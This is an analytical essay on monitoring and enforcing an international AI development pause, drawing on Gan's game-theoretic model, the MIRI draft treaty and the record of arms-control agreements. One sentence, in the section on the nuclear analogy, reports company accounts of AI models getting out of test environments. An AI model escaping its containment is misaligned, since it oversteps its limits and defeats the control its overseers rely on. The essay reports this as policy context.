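| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worth the cost.

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8, so Gan's planned 36-month pause would last essentially as long as intended. The model stops applying then because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the other country restarted on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not start the pause at all. If the country that had been cheated needed two months to restart its programme, the pause would hold only until month 10.9.

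The pause is more fragile when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Even at the start, such a follower, six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. The two could never reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. This is discouraging for the United States and China if their computing power converges.

Gan's model also suggests that a pause would last longer if both countries committed to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. The pause would then be worth more to each country, and in the example it would hold until month 25.5. Detection standards could also become stricter over time. A one-year deadline for finding violations would suit the start of the pause, but by month 12 a cheater could catch up in less than nine months.

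The results are relevant to Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Five years is much longer than any pause in Gan's main examples, so the agreement would need cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips.

### What the model leaves out

The 18.9 months are an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and to control of AI, and that other inputs are illustrative too. The result depends heavily on some of these inputs, including the risk of catastrophe in a race, which the payoffs above set at 40 percent. The AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes the course of AI development, implies a risk of 80 percent if both countries race from the start. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so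 its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less dangerous. In that case, cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28 percent, avoiding the race would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

A pause therefore requires governments to fear a race, but not so much that they would never resume it. This may be Gan's most useful result, since it does not depend on the exact dates.

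The model also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes it. In Gan's calculations, if the leader waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated, the follower would pull ahead for a time and then fall behind again. The leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If a temporary lead had little value, countries would have less reason to cheat and timing would matter less.

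Other omissions probably make the estimate too optimistic. In the model, inspectors' findings are always true and everyone accepts them. Real findings can be uncertain. The American government called tremors near China's test site in 2020 a nuclear explosion, but the test-ban organisation could not identify them. The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military and commercial secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. It includes only two countries, so nobody outside the agreement can catch up while they wait.

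However, Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. The draft treaty would let its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If the supply stopped growing, a cheater would have no more chips to use late in the pause than at the start, and the time to respond would stay about the same. The model also leaves out repeated dealings between governments. Governments might cooperate more readily if they expected to deal with each other again.

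The larger difficulty is how much uncertainty governments could tolerate. The minimum level of monitoring deters a calculating government by making a secret programme a slightly unattractive gamble, but such a programme would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. On Gan's figures, reducing the chance of success to one half at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 1.56, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Reducing it to 10 percent would lower the payoff by about 5.2.

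Arms control agreements have often left some doubt about compliance. The American and Soviet governments accepted that the rules of their 1987 missile treaty might not catch all cheating, because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between them. Their 1963 argument over the number of inspections was also about how much doubt each could accept. But MIRI believes that a single hidden AI project could be fatal to everyone, and for anyone who agrees, a 68 percent chance that such a project succeeds is far too high. People who think a violation would bring only a temporary advantage can accept a much higher chance.

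### What great powers have agreed to before

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager ask which forms of control have worked for powerful technologies with military uses. They find only one multilateral form with a strong precedent, which they call NPT+. Under it, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it and prevent others from getting it. In return, the others share in its civilian benefits.

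Such a regime is easier to create because it requires little of the countries that enforce it. Monitoring can also be less intrusive, because customs officers and intelligence services can watch goods crossing borders without looking inside a rival's laboratories. The regime doesn't always need the consent of the countries it restricts, as American controls on chip exports show. Its weaknesses are that exporters want to sell, the great powers make exceptions for their friends, and non-members resent being excluded.

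Under NPT+, the leading powers are free to keep developing AI. Whether this is safe depends on how much they would gain by going further. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and hit back, another warhead added little, so they could agree to limits. If each more powerful AI system brings another large advantage, the leading powers will keep taking risks to get it. NPT+ does not address the fear of a race between the United States and China, because it restrains other countries.

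An agreement like the MIRI draft would restrain the right ones, but Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider several apparent exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that nuclear arms had already made unnecessary for the great powers.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower had much use for, and it limited deployment, not development.
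- The ABM Treaty restricted defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

The pattern is persuasive, but it depends partly on how "substitute" is defined. Almost any weapon that a state has given up can be said to have had one, especially in hindsight. The United States and the Soviet Union both valued the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty, yet each still had other ways to deliver a warhead. Few technologies have been as powerful as nuclear weapons and also had no substitute, so states have had few chances to set a precedent. Such an agreement would be new, but the record doesn't show that it would be impossible.

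For any proposed limit on AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues would ask how quickly others could discover a violation, how quickly the violator could succeed, and whether anyone could stop it between discovery and success. They would also ask what position each power would be in if the agreement collapsed, and how states could get from the present situation to the agreement.

Gan's model covers the first two questions, and the draft treaty relies on force for the third. The fourth is harder for both. A cap on training could keep several countries at a similar level, just short of a dangerous advance, so more of them would be tempted to break out if the agreement failed. Gan's finding that near-equal rivals have less time to respond supports this worry. A leading country would also give up its lead, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would be hard to offer it anything worth as much in return.

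Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single body would control the most advanced AI and the chips needed for it. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, after concluding that inspections alone could not provide security, but the plan failed. A monopoly would require less monitoring of how each country uses its chips, but whoever captured the body would have enormous power. They conclude that it is too early to say which of the three approaches is most feasible.

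### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Most of these proposals borrow from the nuclear regime. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA as a model. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips.

A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that it is a mistake to treat the atomic bomb as a model for governing AI. According to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the essay gives several reasons. Inspectors can account for nuclear material, but anyone can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model. Governments built the bomb and still control it, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives are developing AI. Nuclear technology has a limited number of uses, while AI can be used almost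 anywhere.

The essay also argues that admirers of the nuclear regime overstate its past success. It attributes the end of many weapons programmes to superpower pressure, high costs and sometimes air strikes, and says the regime did little to stop governments that were determined to get the bomb. The world also came close to nuclear war, for example during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and avoided it partly through luck.

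The essay's history is largely right, and it weakens any claim that inspections alone kept the number of nuclear states low. It is less damaging to proposals like the MIRI draft, which do not rely on inspections alone. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, includes the pressure, trade restrictions and threats of force that the essay credits with much of the regime's success. Scher and colleagues also say that a precedent shows only that states can agree to a measure, not that the measure works.

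Advocates of a treaty can also answer the point about copying, because under their proposals inspectors would count chips rather than models, much as the IAEA counts uranium. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. The comparison holds only as long as a dangerous model needs a great many of them. Better algorithms reduce the number needed, by about threefold a year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent further improvements in algorithms.

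Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work permanently at every commercial nuclear power station in the country, and foreign inspectors visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits on companies would be politically easier than limits on states, because a government could let outsiders inspect a company's work more readily than its own. But they doubt that governments will leave the most advanced AI to companies for long.

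That makes military data centres the hardest case. The draft treaty would allow lighter inspections at facilities that matter for national security, with fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. Few governments would sign without this concession, because stricter checks would reveal more military secrets, but a government that wanted to hide a project would put it in those facilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a rival will trust a monitoring device only if it can examine how the device works, and that this knowledge would also help the rival interfere with the device.

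The essay's last objection concerns political will. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, and AI has had no comparable event. The companies' reports of models getting out of test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents did no large-scale harm, and the essay argues that they are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for controls. It also warns against waiting for a disaster. Advocates of a treaty agree, and Scher and colleagues want a text ready for when governments change their minds.

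## What the effective regimes had in common

Arms agreements have changed what some governments do but not others, sometimes under the same treaty. The table compares what a state would gain by breaking each set of rules (B), how likely others were to find out in time (p), and what happened to violators (C). These are the terms in the simple rule for when cheating is worthwhile. The ratings are rough judgements, because governments hide how tempted they are to cheat.

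| Regime | Gain from breaking the rule | Chance of timely detection | What followed a breach | Were the necessary states in? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members | Low for most, high for a few such as South Korea | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Pressure, mostly American | Most, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Yes for a few, with help from alliances and threats |
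| Iraq, North Korea and Iran | High | Poor at first, good once inspectors had wide access | Sanctions, bargains and war | Yes, until North Korea left the treaty and the United States left the Iran deal | For some years |
| Nuclear test bans | Low for the United States and Russia, higher for China and India | Very good, except for tiny tests | Sanctions, which lasted only against North Korea | Most signed, but too few ratified | Probably in China and India, not in North Korea |
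| American-Russian limits | High during the Cold War, then lower | Good while inspections lasted | The rival could match the breach or leave | Yes, until China's arsenal grew | Yes, most clearly in 1987 |
| Chemical weapons | Low for most | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | Lost votes and expelled diplomats, and air strikes on Syria | Nearly all | Yes for stockpiles, only partly in Syria |
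| Biological weapons | Low for most, but not in Soviet eyes | Very poor | Almost nothing | Nearly all | Little sign of it |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Low in peacetime, higher near Russia | Fair, through private researchers | Protests | No | Yes in Britain and Finland, though Finland later left the mine ban |
| Existing AI commitments | High | Poor | Nothing so far | The United States and China both signed only the 2023 declaration | Unclear |
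| Proposed AI agreements | Very high if a lead proves decisive | Good for large clusters, poor for algorithms | On paper, a renewed race, sanctions or force | Only if the United States and China both join | Untested |

Neither good monitoring nor nearly universal membership separates the successes from the failures. North Korea tested nuclear bombs even though other countries were certain to detect them, and Finland destroyed its landmines even though no inspectors checked. The ban on biological weapons had nearly universal membership, but the Soviet Union still cheated on a huge scale.

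The gain from cheating explains more. A regime makes no difference to a state that doesn't want the weapon, or to one that wants it more than it fears the consequences. It can affect only the governments in between. If the expected penalty (the chance of detection, p, times the penalty if caught, C) is 12, those are the states whose gain from cheating, B, is between 0 and 12. If the chance of detection halves, the range shrinks to between 0 and 6. A weak regime can therefore be effective, but only with governments that are mildly tempted.

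### Evidence from 53 treaties

Comparing only a few cases makes it easy to choose convenient ones. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, instead reviewed 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. The team searched about 24,000 records to find them, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Only about 82 studies gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

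The studies measured very different things, from child labour to air pollution, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error is the usual measure of how far off an estimate could be by chance. If one study finds that a treaty reduced some harm by 4 percent, with a standard error of 2, its Z-statistic is 2. Another study with four times as much data might find the same 4 percent with a standard error of 1, which gives a Z-statistic of 4. The pooled results therefore show how clearly the effects stand out from chance, but reveal much less about their size.

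Only treaties on trade and finance reliably did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In those five fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, defined in the study as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose. Poirier and Hoffman add in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

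The review found no effect from oversight and transparency without enforcement, which weakens the case for relying on monitoring and reputation. Poirier and Hoffman go further and conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

That conclusion is too strong for arms control. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports enforcement mechanisms in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental ones, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security matters. Outside trade and finance, the finding about enforcement therefore depends on two environmental treaties, and it can't show whether enforcement would help a security treaty.

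The evidence on security may also be thin. The count of 28 combines security treaties with the other three kinds, and the published summaries don't give the number of security studies. The review also left out agreements between only two countries, which excludes all the American-Russian missile treaties, including the 1987 one, which is among the most likely to have changed what a great power did. The 13 studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that CSIS describes are almost evenly split on whether it reduced proliferation.

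Another problem is that a treaty's text may say little about the penalties a violator would face. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no sanctions, but American law does. New START had none either, yet each side could load more warheads if the other cheated. Poirier found that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably for a similar reason. A country whose partner breaks a promise on tariffs can raise its own. By contrast, a government that mistreats its own citizens does little direct harm to other governments, so they have less reason to respond. Arms treaties are more like trade treaties in this respect, which is a good reason not to apply the human rights results to them directly.

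Researchers in other fields also disagree about enforcement. *Durable institution under fire?* cites work on the International Criminal Court suggesting that a weakly enforced institution can still deter some violations, and environmental research that found enforcement matters more when states have strong incentives to cheat. The two findings are compatible, and the second is more relevant to nuclear weapons and advanced AI.

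Some treaties were associated with worse conduct. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was linked to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, concern for reputation gave those governments a reason to sign but not to comply.

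### Signing, ratifying and socialisation

The review found the largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signing. Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. The team concludes that successful treaties work mainly through socialisation and norms. Negotiations bring officials together and draw in campaigners and the press, so governments may come to accept a rule before it binds them. Britain's decision during the Dublin conference to give up its cluster munitions fits this explanation well.

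But the selection effect could produce the same pattern. Governments often sign a treaty once they have decided to change course, so the change will appear around the time of signing and the later legal steps will seem to add nothing. The importance of socialisation is also hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, since a treaty's penalties normally apply only after it enters into force. Perhaps the prospect of penalties affects what governments expect of one another when they sign, or the two findings may come from different treaties.

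Expectations also matter in Gan's model of an AI pause. Even when monitoring is good enough to sustain a pause, a race between the two countries remains a stable outcome, because neither gains by stopping alone. Each has to believe that the other will stop too. Negotiations could help create that belief, so socialisation could matter even between rivals, although they would still need monitoring and a credible response to keep the pause going.

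### How strictly have arms agreements been checked?

The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 the Centre held an online research sprint where more than 20 teams used the data, according to its *AMC Data*. The sprint lasted two days, so the results are preliminary.

Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The score combines six features:

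- the number of ways to check compliance
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent
- what the agreement provides for satellites and other national means of monitoring

The first two features get the most weight. The team chose the weights itself, and changing them in its online tool shifts the ranking, so small differences between scores mean little.

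| Agreement | Verification score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Collapsed |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
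| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

The four agreements with the strictest verification have all ended, while the three with the weakest are still in force. Governments insist on strict checks when they distrust each other and the stakes are high, and agreements made in those conditions are also the most likely to break down, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections destroy treaties. No country is known to have put nuclear weapons in Antarctica or on the seabed, but few had much reason to. A high verification score is therefore a better guide to how difficult an agreement was than to whether it worked.

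Miars and colleagues find that agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, with many exceptions. They think politics explains the exceptions. Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and able to insist on tough checks, while agreements among many countries had weaker ones. For AI, they consider reporting requirements more feasible than deep access to models and training data. That may be realistic, but the proposed limits on training need the deeper access.

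In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Haimi Tefera and colleagues sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Nearly 40 percent, the largest group, have none. The others have independent inspection, unverified reports, or only a way to raise concerns. Each agreement counts equally, so an obscure nineteenth-century pact weighs as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The categories are also loose, since they place SALT under independent inspection although its parties relied on their own satellites. Tefera and colleagues show that governments often agree to limits without arranging any checks, but they don't test whether those limits had less effect.

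Baker uses a stricter definition and finds more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. In all other areas of arms control since the Second World War, he counts only two major ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Most knowledge about verifying arms agreements therefore comes from nuclear weapons, which are unusually expensive and hard to make.

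### Conditions the record supports

Several conditions recur in the cases where a regime changed what a tempted government did. Each has at least one exception. The conditions often occur together, so a handful of cases can't show how much each one contributed.

A regime is easier to maintain when states would gain little by cheating. The chemical ban is the clearest example, since the United States and Russia had little use for their old stockpiles by the time they finished destroying them. The INF Treaty counts against this condition because both sides valued the missiles they gave up, though each had other ways to deliver a warhead. AI looks like a hard case. Dasdan argues that it promises both military and economic advantages, while chemical and biological weapons have limited strategic value and nuclear weapons are valuable only to the military. These are judgements rather than measurements,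 but it is difficult to name an earlier weapon that companies also expected to bring them large profits.

States gain less from cheating when they have another source of security. South Korea could do without its own bomb partly because the United States protected it. Finland is a counterexample. It destroyed its mines while it was outside NATO, joined in 2023 and gave notice two years later that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The invasion of Ukraine had apparently made mines seem more valuable to Finland's government, even though allies were now bound to defend it. For AI, it is hard to see what would reassure a country that feared a rival's superintelligence, except confidence that nobody was building one.

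In an effective regime, others must be able to see the forbidden activity without learning too much else. The best evidence is Soviet conduct under two 1972 agreements. The Soviet Union accepted limits on missile silos, which American satellites could count, but expanded a biological weapons programme that nobody could inspect. It presumably valued its reputation equally in both cases, so reputation is unlikely to explain the difference. But visibility alone is not enough, as North Korea's announced nuclear tests show.

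Visibility also depends on how concentrated the activity is. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or more than two per facility. At the rate of inspections before the pandemic, the average chemical plant would have waited about 20 years for a visit. Large AI data centres are few enough, at least for now, to inspect as often as nuclear facilities, but the work inside them is much more sensitive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this conflict between openness and security makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. Better AI tools may not resolve the conflict, because they would help inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

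Someone must also be willing to respond to violations, and the response must depend on what the violator does. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons work because the United States could withdraw its support if they continued and keep protecting them if they stopped. Iran lost that incentive in 2018, when the United States reimposed sanctions although Iran was complying, and it soon began to exceed the limits. Britain is the exception, since it gave up cluster munitions under pressure from voters and other governments, without any threat of punishment. Such pressure works best on a government that already cares about the opinion of those applying it.

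In the harder cases, governments also got something for complying. Iran accepted strict inspections in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. Rewards can fail, as when North Korea took fuel oil for freezing its plutonium plants while secretly working on enriching uranium. For AI, the obvious rewards are access to chips and markets. These would matter least to the two leading powers, whose restraint matters most, and most to countries that can't make their own chips.

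A regime is more likely to work when only a few states are essential and all of them belong. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles without other countries' agreement as long as other arsenals were small. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds. He suggested that smaller groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. Poirier and Hoffman add that seeking consensus among many governments may weaken a treaty's text.

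The Mine Ban Treaty is evidence against both explanations. Its 122 original signatories agreed on a strict text because delegations could decide by vote, and the treaty later led Finland to destroy its mines. But nobody's safety depended on Finland's mines as each superpower's depended on the other's missiles. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), also from the Uppsala sprint, recommends starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while governments prepare a broader institution. The recommendation is based partly on the paper's finding that the number of parties to an agreement is the best predictor of its type of inspection. That finding shows what governments have usually been able to negotiate, which is not necessarily what works best.

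Finally, governments need time to respond after they discover a violation. Missile silos take many months to build, so neither superpower could gain a large advantage before the other noticed and responded. North Korea shows that time alone achieves little, since other governments had about 14 years between the first finding of its undeclared plutonium and its first nuclear test.

With AI the time may be much shorter. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up so quickly that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries are already level, an agreement in the model can last only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months for it to be decisive. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive in practice, and the two governments might disagree.
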